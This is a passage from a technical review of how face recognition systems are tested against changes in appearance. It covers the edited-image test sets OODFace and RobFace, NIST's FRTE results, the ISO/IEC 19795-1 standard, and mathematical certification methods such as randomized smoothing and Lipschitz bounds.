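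The 0.98 is a problem for LFW-V as a test, because ranking the models by their ordinary LFW scores would give nearly the same order. Kang and colleagues suggest that the training photographs already contain enough variation in age, accessories and so on to make good models robust to it. Another possibility is that the edits mostly make every pair slightly harder, in which case LFW-V is more a harder version of LFW than a measure of something new. YTF-V fits the pattern less well. ArcFace and ElasticFace score higher than AdaFace on its unedited frames, but the edits lower their scores more, so AdaFace scores higher than both on the edited frames.

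Because the images are fixed, Kang and colleagues could also send them to three commercial services whose models are secret. Over the ten edits, Tencent averages 97.1%, Alibaba's Aliyun 97.0% and iFLYTEK 94.1%. The researchers chose the best threshold for each service on each dataset, which an operator can't do with unlabelled faces. None of the services rejected an image with an appearance edit, but they often detected no face in corrupted images.

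Kang and colleagues checked whether the edits are realistic by comparing four models' scores on faces edited to look older or younger with their scores on real photographs from AgeDB, a collection of portraits taken at different ages. The models rank in the same order on both sets. However, the scores on real photographs are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be in a test of only 200 pairs. If the test was that small, the half-point gaps between neighbouring models are each a difference of one pair.

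### RobFace: a fixed set that imitates a search

OODFace measures the average effect of ordinary changes. RobFace, the fixed test set introduced in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), is meant to approximate the result of a worst-case search. It relies on edits that harm one model also harming others, as BoundStyle's edits did.

The test set covers eight types of change. Glasses, face masks, age and pose are semantic edits, though the glasses are based on a 2016 attack that used specially patterned frames. Two others add faint pixel noise, and the last two, lighting and lens distortion, change the picture more than the person.

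Zhang and Sun first generate candidates for each type by running a gradient search against a single recognition model on 6,000 pairs of photographs, with 100 steps per pair. The search saves an edited image only if it harms the match more than every earlier version did, so each pair has a series of images from nearly harmless to very harmful. The search produces about 600,000 candidates for glasses.

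They then choose a small subset. Each candidate gets a variable z that is 1 if the image goes into the suite and 0 if it stays out. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising selections, looks for the values of z that best meet three aims:

- the suite's scores for five tuning models correlate as closely as possible with the robust accuracies from PGD, the gradient search that Pérez and colleagues also used;
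- the chosen images cause many errors;
- the models' scores are well spread out.

For glasses, 2,334 images survive. To test a new model, one runs it on these images and reports the share of correct answers.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so scores can be perfectly correlated without being equal. If a PGD search gives three models 20, 50 and 80%, and a test suite gives them 40, 55 and 70%, the correlation is 1. RobFace can therefore rank models in the same order as a search while giving very different percentages. This happens with lighting, where the correlation is 0.99 despite a visible gap between the two sets of scores.

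| Type of change | Correlation with PGD, all models |
|---|---|
| Face masks, age, pose, lighting | 0.99 |
| Lens distortion, L2 noise | 0.97 |
| L∞ noise | 0.92 |
| Glasses | 0.90 |

L2 and L∞ are two ways of limiting the size of the noise. These correlations include the five models that Zhang and Sun used to fit the suite. On the three held-out models, the correlation averages 0.95, but with only three points, two unrelated sets of scores would correlate at 0.95 or more about one time in ten. Similar results for eight types of change make luck an unlikely explanation, but the evidence comes from very few models.

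In an experiment with the glasses, Zhang and Sun kept only the first of the three aims. The correlation rose to 1.0 on the tuning models but fell to −0.83 on the held-out models, so the suite ranked the held-out models roughly backwards. When they replaced the gradient search for candidates with random sampling, the overall correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.19.

Zhang and Sun acknowledge that PGD can miss failures too, and tried to reduce the problem by running their searches for a long time.

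Zhang and Sun report that RobFace is around 200 times as fast as their two reference methods, or more. These are PGD and CLEVER, which estimates robustness mathematically but handles only pixel noise. Averaged over nine models, their timings make RobFace about 224 times as fast as CLEVER but 143 times as fast as PGD, with the PGD figure ranging from 50 to 426 depending on the model. RobFace takes about 40 seconds on average to test one type of change, while PGD takes over an hour and a half. Building the suite takes nearly ten hours per type of change, not counting the reference searches on the tuning models, but it only has to be done once.

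### Training on the test, and failures it misses

A developer can train a model on a public test set, and the model's score then no longer predicts how well it will handle other edits. The 2018 version of the ImageNet-C paper forbids training on the 75 damaged versions, but this rule depends on everyone's honesty. Kang and colleagues instead suggest training on the OODFace data as a promising route to more robust models. That may well work, but a model trained this way would need a different test.

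*Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services* describes a model that adjusts to corrupted images during use, without retraining, and reports accuracy gains of up to 41.5% under the most severe corruptions. A fixed test would need a rule on whether a model may adapt to the test images in this way.

Zhang and Sun propose keeping the test suite's random seed secret, so that a model can't be trained on the exact suite an examiner will use. The genetic algorithm starts from a random selection, so a different seed produces a different suite. They tried this on a model that had failed every glasses test. After training on the public suite, the model scored 98% on that suite but 52% on one from a new seed, which exposed much of the inflation in the first score. Zhang and Sun attribute the remaining 52 points to real improvement, because training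 on the suite is a form of adversarial training. Some of it may also be memorization, because both suites are selected from the same pool of candidates.

Keeping a test set secret doesn't help it catch failures peculiar to one model. Shapira and colleagues' adversarially trained RepVGG model did far better on edits made for the version without adversarial training than against a search aimed at the trained model itself, and its score on a fixed set would have been close to the higher one. Zhang and Sun answer that the suite doesn't need to contain each model's own worst edits as long as its scores correlate with those from a search. That is reasonable for models similar to the ones they tuned it on, but for a model with a new kind of defence, someone has to run the search as well to find out whether the correlation holds.

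This objection applies less to OODFace, which makes no claim about worst cases. Its more serious gap is that it changes one thing at a time, except at the levels that combine glasses with bangs. A model could pass every edit in LFW-V and still fail on an older face that is also turned and smiling.

### Sets made with diffusion models

OODFace's four editing tools date from 2018 to 2022. Diffusion models have since become the usual way to edit photographs. But nobody seems to have published a diffusion-based counterpart to LFW-V, with named attributes, graded levels and a recognition score, and the closest collections serve other purposes.

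*SEED* (Zhu and Zheng, 2025) contains over 90,000 face images that diffusion models have edited one to four times in a row, with a record of each edit and the region it changed. It was built for tracing how an image was manipulated. Its sequences of edits could also be used to study the combinations that OODFace leaves out, if someone first checked which images still show the same person.

*AlignFace* (2026) aims to measure how similar two faces look to people. It altered photographs with diffusion models, geometric warping and an older type of generator, changing between 3 and 15 of 20 facial attributes at random strengths. People then compared two altered versions of each face and chose the one that looked more like the original. Because the set was built to match human judgements of similarity, it has no severity levels and no pass mark for recognition models.

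Other recent work covers changes that are less common in everyday life. *AIFR* (2026) deals with portraits that diffusion models have redrawn in anime style or added makeup to, and cites two other datasets of stylised faces, Stylized-Face and StyleID. Redrawing a face in anime style alters it much more than new glasses or ten years of ageing, and a border agency has little reason to require its system to recognise the result.

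## Tests on real photographs

Suppose Anna's passport photograph dates from 2014 and a border camera photographed her again in 2026. Nobody has edited either picture, so there is no dispute about whether an editing tool turned her into someone else. Her skin, weight and hair have also changed as they really do over twelve years, whereas an edit for age changes whatever the generator learned to associate with age.

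The tester still needs a reliable record of who is in each photograph and enough pairs that differ in the right way. To get these, researchers compile public collections, government agencies use archives that outsiders can't see, and some laboratories recruit and photograph people.

### Public sets built around one factor

Most public sets copy LFW's format but differ in how their compilers chose the same-person pairs. Celebrities in Frontal-Profile (CFP), the 2016 collection behind CFP-FP, contains ten frontal and four profile photographs of each person. AgeDB (2017) has tests with age gaps of 5, 10, 20 and 30 years, the last of which is AgeDB-30. Cross-Age LFW (CALFW, 2017) and Cross-Pose LFW (CPLFW, 2018) use new pairs of photographs of the people in LFW, chosen for larger differences in age and pose respectively.

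CALFW and CPLFW also differ from LFW in their pairs of strangers. Many of these pairs in LFW differ in gender or race, which makes them easy to tell apart, while the strangers in each pair in the newer sets share both. The 2019 paper that introduced ArcFace reported 99.8% accuracy on LFW, 95.5% on CALFW and 92.1% on CPLFW. Some of the drop of nearly eight points on CPLFW may come from the harder pairs of strangers rather than from pose.

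*Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (2024) comes closer to separating the factors. It introduced two sets of photograph pairs: Hadrian, with challenging differences in facial hair, and Eclipse, with under- or overexposed photographs. Each set keeps differences in the other factor small, so if a model does well on Eclipse and badly on Hadrian, facial hair is a plausible reason. The photographs come from MORPH, a collection of police portraits, so the people in them do not appear in the popular training sets that researchers gather from the web, whereas people in celebrity test sets might. Fifteen models were less accurate on both sets than on the usual test sets.

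All these sets are too small to test a strict threshold. Some government tests set the threshold at one false match in a million, but a set of 6,000 pairs includes only 3,000 pairs of strangers, so the lowest nonzero false match rate it can measure is one in 3,000.

### How NIST runs its evaluation

The largest tests on real photographs are in NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which was part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023. Developers send their algorithms to NIST as compiled software libraries, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers never see. The evaluation runs continuously, and each developer may submit one algorithm every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). Because NIST treats the software as a black box, it can test commercial products, but it can't run gradient searches on them.

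In the 1:1 tests, NIST collects the match scores, finds the threshold T at which the FMR has a chosen value, and reports the FNMR at that threshold:

choose T so that FMR(T) = 0.000001, then report FNMR(T)

This makes algorithms comparable despite their different score scales. The strangers in a comparison are usually of the same gender, as in CALFW.

The photographs come from real government business, and NIST groups them by how someone took them:

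- Visa photographs are good frontal portraits of applicants from more than 100 countries.
- Mugshots are police portraits of more than a million American adults, taken in controlled conditions.
- Border photographs come from webcams that officers point at travellers, often with a turned head or a bright background.
- Kiosk photographs come from an unattended camera above a touchscreen. Most people are looking down at the screen, and the camera cuts off part of the face of some tall or short people.
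- Profile photographs are side views from the same session as a frontal mugshot. NIST uses them in 1:N tests only.

### Results from August to October 2026

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* records the figures in NIST's table as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology is a competitor, but it also gives the best result and the median for each test. The table has one algorithm from each of 451 developers, though not every developer has a result in every test.

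| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot and mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

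For the median algorithm, a gap of 12 years raises the FNMR by about two fifths, and a 45-degree difference in pose makes it five times as high. For the best algorithms, the FNMR is essentially the same with and without the 12-year gap, and the 45-degree difference in pose adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Kiosk photographs are by far the hardest, even at a more lenient threshold than the border tests use. They combine a lowered head with cropping and poor light, and the table does not separate the effects of the three.

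The ageing result applies to adults. *NIST Symposium*, a 2024 set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, describes a 1:N test with 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million travellers. An algorithm from Clearview AI seems to have missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who were teenagers in the enrolled photograph and returned ten years later. Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60.

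According to Neurotechnology, the two restricted tests in the table also restrict the comparisons between strangers, so the pose test compares strangers only if their heads are at least 45 degrees apart. If NIST sets the threshold on those comparisons, the threshold may differ from the one in the unrestricted test. A border agency uses one threshold for everybody, so its FNMR for travellers with turned heads could then differ from the one in the table.

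An algorithm's rank depends on the type of photograph. Neurotechnology's algorithm has an FNMR of 0.22% on mugshots, which is close to the best, but its FNMR of 0.96% in the 45-degree test is four times the best. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that an algorithm from the American company ROC placed fourth on mugshots, fifth on pairs of border photographs and fourteenth in the 45-degree test.

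The 1:N tests show the same pattern. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in "most" scenarios, including every mugshot search, one of which had a gallery of 12 million people, and the search that compares visa and border photographs. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between companies are narrowing and that they now compete on profile photographs, among other things. By mid-September a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, had joined the leaders, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026). *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leaders in the 1:1 tests had also changed and that differences in accuracy between demographic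 groups persisted.

In October, NIST set a new minimum accuracy in 1:1 verification that new participants must reach before entering its 1:N evaluation (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) had likewise covered only developers who had already shown high 1:1 accuracy. Such a rule saves NIST from running huge searches with weak software. It also means that 1:N results typically come from a stronger group of algorithms than 1:1 results.

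### Why profile searches do not isolate pose

One would expect the search with profile photographs to show what a 90-degree turn of the head does to recognition. An example from March 2023, in Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, shows why it doesn't. The table gives the share of searches in which Neurotechnology's algorithm missed a person who was in the gallery of 1.6 million mugshots:

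| What counts as a miss | Frontal photograph | Profile photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The right person scores below the threshold | 0.26% | 16.00% |
| The right person is not ranked first | 0.10% | 5.81% |

The upper row uses a threshold at which 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery wrongly return a match. NIST recommends this kind of measure for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, and the ranking measure for police investigations, where a person reviews the candidates.

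Both rows use the same software, photographs and pose, but the miss rate for profiles is 16% in one and under 6% in the other. In at least ten of every 100 profile searches, the algorithm ranked the right person first but with a score below the threshold. That threshold depends on strangers' scores. If profile photographs change strangers' scores as well as the right person's, the miss rate reflects both changes.

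The frontal and profile searches may also differ in the time between photographs. Suppose the police photographed a man in 2015 and again in 2020. A search with his 2020 frontal portrait has to match the one taken five years earlier. But if the gallery holds the 2020 frontal portrait, a search with his 2020 profile can match a photograph from the same session, with the same age, haircut and lighting. Comparing the two searches would then understate the effect of pose.

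The best result on frontal photographs and the best on profiles may come from different companies, so comparing them adds another difference. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that in February 2023, CloudWalk led the profile test and Idemia led the search of 12 million mugshots.

### Matched pairs

A matched-pair design would solve most of these problems. The tester takes the man's frontal and profile photographs from 2020, searches for both in a gallery that holds only his portrait from 2015, and applies the same threshold each time. With 10,000 such people, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

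| | Found from the profile | Missed from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Found from the frontal view | 9,380 | 600 |
| Missed from the frontal view | 5 | 15 |

The profile search misses 615 of 10,000 people and the frontal search misses 20, so turning the head raises the miss rate by 5.95 percentage points. Each person's age, sex, skin tone and years since the enrolled portrait are the same in both searches, so they can't explain the difference. NIST's archive already has suitable photographs for such a test, with frontal and profile views from the same sessions.

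Without matching, factors that vary together are easy to confuse. Grother, Ngan and Watson show that the FNMR of one competitive algorithm ranged from 0.16% to 0.54% depending on the traveller's country of birth. They explain that many cameras underexpose dark skin, which removes detail that the algorithm needs. Part of what looks like a weakness of the algorithm may therefore come from the camera.

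Where exact matches don't exist, a tester can balance the groups instead. In the ageing test with 3.8 million searches, NIST balanced the searches by sex, age group and number of years elapsed, so that having too many teenagers among the pairs of photographs taken furthest apart could not distort the result. Balancing only works for factors that someone has recorded, and archives rarely record whether a person has started wearing makeup. NIST has also used software to draw face masks onto border photographs, which holds everything else constant but raises the earlier doubts about editing tools again.

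### Scenario tests with recruited people

Researchers can also create matched pairs themselves. In a scenario test, volunteers use a complete recognition system in a room that imitates, for example, an airport gate. The tester can photograph each volunteer with and without glasses a minute apart, then repeat the comparison under dimmer lights. Both photographs are real, and the tester knows what changed. This method can't measure the effects of ageing unless the volunteers return years later.

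Scenario tests also capture failures that never reach an archive. A camera may find no face, or reject a picture as too poor, and a test on stored photographs will not count that person. Grother and colleagues point out that a strict quality check raises the number of failed captures and lowers the FNMR afterwards. If each person gets one attempt, the share of genuine users whom the system turns away is

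false rejection rate = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

where FTA, the failure-to-acquire rate, is the share of people for whom the camera delivers no usable picture. Suppose gate A accepts every picture and has an FNMR of 3%, while gate B rejects 2.5% of people at the camera and has an FNMR of 0.5%. Gate B looks six times as good on FNMR alone, but both gates turn away about 3% of genuine travellers.

Rejecting poor pictures doesn't always help, either. In tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, photographs with poor quality scores often matched anyway, according to *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026).

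The drawback of scenario tests is that time and cost limit them to hundreds of people. Grother and colleagues also note that nobody can repeat one exactly. If 500 volunteers each try once and the system recognises all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Several of the lowest FNMRs in NIST's table are less than half that.

### What ISO/IEC 19795-1 fixes

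The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Biometric performance testing and reporting: Principles and framework*, first published in 2006 and substantially revised in 2021. It covers fingerprints, irises and voices as well as faces, and defines the error rates, including FMR, FNMR and FTA. It separates errors in comparing two samples from errors in a whole transaction, in which a person may get several attempts. It also distinguishes technology tests on stored samples, such as FRTE, from scenario tests and from operational tests, which observe a system in actual use. Testers must meet its requirements for planning the test, recording the data and reporting the results, so that readers can see whom they tested and under what conditions.

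Under the standard's rule of thumb for sample size, the "rule of 30", a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. At an FNMR of 0.2%, that takes 15,000 independent same-person comparisons. LFW and sets of its size have about 3,000, which would yield six errors.

ISO/IEC 19795-1 does not specify which changes in appearance a face recognition model should withstand, how large those changes should be, or what score counts as a pass. Two laboratories can both follow it while one tests the effect of ten years of ageing and the other tests the effect of sunglasses.

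### Rare combinations, wrong labels and closed archives

Even a huge archive contains few pairs of photographs with unusual combinations of differences. Suppose 5% of same-person pairs differ in glasses, 2% in pose by 45 degrees or more, and 3% in age by 12 years or more. If these differences are independent, all three occur together in three pairs out of 100,000. A set with 3,000 same-person pairs would probably contain none, and one with a million would contain about 30. If an algorithm failed on a tenth of those 30, the tester would see only three errors, when the rule requires 30. Worst-case search is meant for such combinations, and tests on real photographs can't replace it.

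Archives also over-represent people who cooperate with the camera. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate of about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, but cautions that accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure. In 2023, NIST's 1:1 evaluation still included press-style photographs of people who were not posing, and the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) on them was 2.93%. None of the six tests of October 2026 includes similar photographs.

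Errors in the labels matter more as algorithms improve. If a clerk files a photograph under the wrong name, an algorithm that correctly rejects the pair is recorded as making a false non-match. With a measured FNMR of 0.20%, one mislabelled pair in 2,000 would account for a quarter of the apparent errors. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) describes how NIST removed profile views, tattoos and faces printed on T-shirts from its own set of mugshots, which should all have been frontal. After this, every algorithm's miss rate fell.

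Outsiders could not have found those images, because NIST keeps the archive closed. But the secrecy also prevents developers from training on the test photographs, so a better score probably reflects a better algorithm. At one false match in a million, the FNMR of ROC's algorithms fell from 28% in 2017 to below 0.2% in 2023, and memorised test images can't explain that. With a public, nearly saturated set such as LFW, it is much harder to tell progress from familiarity with the test.

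NIST could reduce the secrecy by publishing more about the archive, such as how many pairs differ in glasses, expression or makeup. Its six 1:1 tests single out age and pose but not these three factors, and researchers outside NIST can't add the missing tests.

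## Mathematical guarantees against semantic edits

A search that finds no harmful edit does not show that none exists. Pérez and colleagues demonstrated this by varying the number of starts and steps in their gradient search. ArcFace appeared to withstand every allowed edit on 99.2% of faces when the search used one start and one step per face, but on 83.0% when it used 20 starts of 20 steps each.

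A certificate would prove that no harmful edits remain, but not that the model's answer is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a confidently wrong model can also have a certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of faces on which the model is right and has a certificate covering at least a given region.

### Randomized smoothing

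Exact proofs about neural networks quickly become too slow as the networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the model. In the standard version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the smoothed model makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

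Suppose the original model recognises Anna in 90% of the noisy copies of her photograph. If someone changes the photograph by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. The new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the share of copies recognised as Anna can only fall so far. In the worst case, all the errors lie on the side towards which the cloud moves, and the share is still at least

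Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If d equals σ, Anna's share of the answers is at least Φ(0.28), or 61%. It can't fall to 50% until d reaches 1.28σ, so Anna remains the most common answer up to that distance.

In general, if the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the smoothed model's answer can't change within the radius

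R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The proof assumes nothing about the original network, so it works for networks of any size.

Cohen and colleagues added the noise to pixels. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers within a radius of 1 for 37% of the test images. A change of that size could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each. New glasses change an image of a face far more than that, so this certificate does not cover them.

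### Averaging over random semantic edits

Pérez and colleagues add the noise to the five attributes instead. Their smoothed model draws random amounts of pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, generates a face for each draw, and averages the recognition model's answers:

g(w, δ) = average of F(w + Vᵀ(δ + ε)), with ε drawn from N(0, Σ)

F is the generator followed by the recognition model, which gives a probability for each person in the gallery. V holds the five directions, δ is the edit under test, and ε is the random edit. The covariance matrix Σ determines how much each attribute varies. The answer is certain to stay the same for every edit δ that satisfies

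√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If Σ is the inverse of the budget matrix, the standard deviation of each attribute's noise equals that attribute's budget. The left side is then the size of the edit on the scale used in the worst-case search, where 1 is the edge of the allowed region.

| p_A | p_B | Certified size | Share of the budget region's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.28 | All of it, and more |
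| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 97% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 4% |

The last row covers so little because volume in five dimensions shrinks with the fifth power of size. The earlier example edit, with pose 0.3, age 0.3 and smile 0.4, has size 0.985, so only the first two rows cover it.

### The experiment and its result

Pérez and colleagues tried to certify ArcFace and the two FaceNet models on 500 generated people. For each person, they drew 100 random edits to find the model's most common answer and 10,000 more to estimate that answer's probability. They allowed a 0.1% chance of error in this estimate, so the guarantees are not absolute. The number of draws also limits how large an edit they can certify. Even if all 10,000 draws agree, the certificate reaches only about 3.2 standard deviations of the noise.

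They used two kinds of noise. Equal noise has the same standard deviation, from 0.1 to 1, in all five directions. Attribute-specific noise follows the budgets, at six scales. For each model, they reported the best certificates across all noise levels. This is generous, because anyone deploying a smoothed model has to choose one level.

Even so, they describe the certified accuracy within the budget region as "remarkably low" for all three models. The average certified radius was smaller with attribute-specific noise than with equal noise. They suggest a poor choice of Σ may be the cause.

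That comparison is hard to interpret because the two kinds of certificate can have equal volumes but cover different edits. A stretched region has no single radius, so Pérez and colleagues use the radius of a ball with the same volume, which is 0.46 for the whole budget region. But a ball of that radius extends to more than twice the gender budget and only 57% of the smile budget.

Averaging can also hide the faces that have no certificate. If half the faces had certificates for twice the budget and the other half had none, the average would equal the full budget. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against using this statistic.

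### Does a missing certificate reveal a failure?

Certification does not support Pérez and colleagues' conclusion that it "demonstrates these models can be fooled by stronger attacks". Cohen and colleagues explain that conservative methods, which include smoothing, may fail to certify an image even when no harmful change exists. The formula assumes the worst arrangement of errors consistent with p_A and p_B, and a real model's errors may be arranged differently.

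The noise makes this gap especially wide here. When Σ is the inverse of the budget matrix, about 96% of the random edits fall outside the budget region, and a typical one is about twice the allowed size. Consider three imaginary models that recognise a person perfectly up to some size of edit and never beyond it:

| Recognises every edit up to size | Share of random edits recognised | Certified size if p_B is taken as 1 − p_A |
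|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | None |
| 2 | 45% | None |
| 3 | 89% | 1.23 |

The first two models have a robust accuracy of 100% within the budget but a certified accuracy of zero. Less noise would help them. Halving the standard deviations, for example, would give the second model a certificate up to size 1.23. But at the original noise level, a model has to recognise faces edited far beyond the budget to be certified within it. Pérez and colleagues warn that such edits may change the person's identity, in which case a good model should no longer match the face to the original person.

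The usual sampling procedure can also lose certificates. To save effort, Cohen and colleagues estimate only p_A and set p_B to 1 − p_A, so they never certify an answer with a probability below 50%. With two possible answers, this loses no certificates. In a gallery of 100,000 people, however, the right person might get 45% while no one else gets more than 1%. The full formula would then certify a size of 1.10, but the shortcut would give no certificate. Pérez and colleagues seem to have used the shortcut, since they mention estimating only the top probability.

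Training is another possible cause. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may classify noisy ones badly. Pérez and colleagues used public models without this training.

A certificate for the smoothed model does not protect the original model. *RetrievalGuard* (2022), a smoothing method for image search, explicitly limits its guarantee to the smoothed embedding model. The original might fail on a narrow range of edits that random draws almost never hit. A gradient search would find that failure, even though the smoothed model could still have a large certificate.

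The search showed that ArcFace can be fooled on 753 of 5,000 faces. Without certificates for the others, it is unknown whether ArcFace can be fooled on those too. In a separate comparison, increasing the search from 10 starts of 10 steps to 20 starts of 20 steps lowered ArcFace's robust accuracy only from 84.5% to 83.0%, so there is little sign that a longer search would find many more failures. A fairer test would run the search against the smoothed model. The accuracy under the search would then be an upper limit on that model's true robust accuracy, and the certified accuracy would be a lower limit.

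A border agency would have to use the smoothed model to benefit from the guarantee. For every traveller, it would have to find a code that reproduces the photograph, generate many edited faces and run the recognition model on each. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, though predicting without certifying took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

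### Only images that the generator can produce

The certificate covers only the faces that StyleGAN generates when someone moves one code along five directions. A real photograph of Anna in new glasses will almost never match any of these images exactly, and her hair and the lighting may have changed too, so the proof does not apply to it, even if the edit looks small.

A similar gap exists in *GSmooth* (2022), which certifies image classifiers against what it calls semantic transformations. These include zoom blur and pixelation, though face recognition researchers would usually class them as corruptions. Such changes are hard to analyse directly, so *GSmooth* trains a second network to imitate them and proves its bound for the imitation. How well the proof applies to real blur depends on how accurate the imitation is.

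### Proofs along a path between two faces

Verification through generative models also uses a generator, but not a smoothed model. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) take a photograph of a head and its mirror image and find a code for each. The generator turns the codes on the straight line between these two into heads at intermediate angles. They aim to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every head generated from that line.

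Their method, ApproxLine, follows the whole line through the generator and the classifier, layer by layer. Each layer can bend the line, so it soon consists of many short segments. To keep the number manageable, ApproxLine replaces groups of segments with boxes that contain them. If every box and remaining segment ends up on the same side of the classifier's decision boundary, the proof is complete. If a box crosses the boundary, the proof fails, though the classifier may still be right everywhere on the line.

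ApproxLine can also prove statements about part of the line. In a small example by Mirman and colleagues, a box that holds 60% of the line lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, and the remaining segment crosses it. This proves that the model gives the right answer on at least 60% of the line, whereas an estimate from random samples could be wrong.

Mirman and colleagues verified networks with nearly 100,000 neurons, but the classifiers detected attributes such as baldness rather than identity. Their verification also covered a single line, which is much less than the five-dimensional region of Pérez and colleagues. Formal verification also sometimes returns "not sure", a drawback that Zhang and Sun mention.

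### Lipschitz bounds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L × d. For embeddings of length 1, the match score can't fall by more than the distance the embedding moves. In the invented example at the start, Anna without glasses scored 0.744 against a threshold of 0.50, a margin of 0.244. The system is certain to accept her as long as her image changes by less than 0.244/L.

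*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses the same division to turn a guarantee about embeddings into one about images. According to the paper, without a bound on L, we cannot infer from a safe distance between embeddings how far the image may change.

This kind of certificate needs one run of the model and no random sampling, but it is useful only if L is small. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but usually very loose bound on L. Fifty layers that each amplify changes by at most 1.5 give a bound of over 600 million. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1 and train them to produce large margins, which rules out most existing models. According to Brau and colleagues, standard attention layers, the core of the transformers that some face recognition systems use, have no finite constant.

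Most of these bounds also measure distance in pixels, so adding a pair of glasses counts as a very large change. A guarantee that covers semantic edits would also need to bound how much the generator's image changes when its input code changes. An edit of length d in code space would then move the embedding by at most d times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the generator and the recognition network. Nobody seems to have published such a bound for face recognition.

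*Envisage* (2026), which presents a tool for previewing nose surgery, reports a Lipschitz constant for ArcFace, estimated by adding random noise to 51 faces at five strengths. The median shift in match score was 6 × 10⁻⁶ per unit of pixel change. *Envisage* uses the 95th percentile of its measurements as an upper bound, but about one measurement in 20 exceeded that value, and a deliberate search would probably find larger shifts.

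Underestimating L is dangerous because it makes every certificate too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that uncovered such flaws in one published certifier. The certifier could declare a model robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though harmful changes existed within the certified distance.

### Noise from neighbouring photographs

The closest recent work to a semantic certificate for faces is *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026), which does not use a generator. The method finds the 500 photographs most similar to a given one, calculates the main directions in which they differ, and adds random noise mostly in those directions. The noisy faces have different mouths, eyes, skin tones and hair but remain recognisable as faces, whereas ordinary noise covers a face in speckle.

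The method was tested on a network that detects smiles in celebrity portraits. At a noise level of 0.5, it gave the right answer with a certificate on 92 of 100 photographs, compared with 45 for ordinary smoothing. The 45 is little evidence that ordinary smoothing works, because it scored the same at the highest noise level, where it answered "no smile" every time. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, since the same noise level does not mean the same amount of noise in both. The 92 includes certificates of any size, however small.

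The guarantee also requires the noise to stay fixed as the image changes. Niazi and colleagues calculate that noise from the neighbours of the original photograph. If Anna arrives at the border in new glasses, a system that looks up the neighbours of her new photograph will use different noise, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

Smile detection has only two classes. Niazi and colleagues note that certification gets harder as the number of classes grows, and in face identification every person in the gallery is a class. Nobody seems to have applied the method to identity yet.

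## Is the edited face still the same person?

Every test on edited faces counts a rejected match as a mistake. But if the edited image no longer shows the same person, the rejection is correct and the test wrongly records it as a failure.

Counting edited faces that no longer show the original person can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a search makes a model reject 55 faces out of 100, and 30 of those 55 no longer show the original person. The published robust accuracy would be 45%. But the model correctly accepted 45 of the 70 faces that still show the original person, which is 64%.

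Somebody has to decide whether each edited face still shows the same person. The researchers can do it themselves, or leave it to a second recognition model or a panel of people. They can avoid this judgment only by using unedited photographs.

### The researchers' own eye

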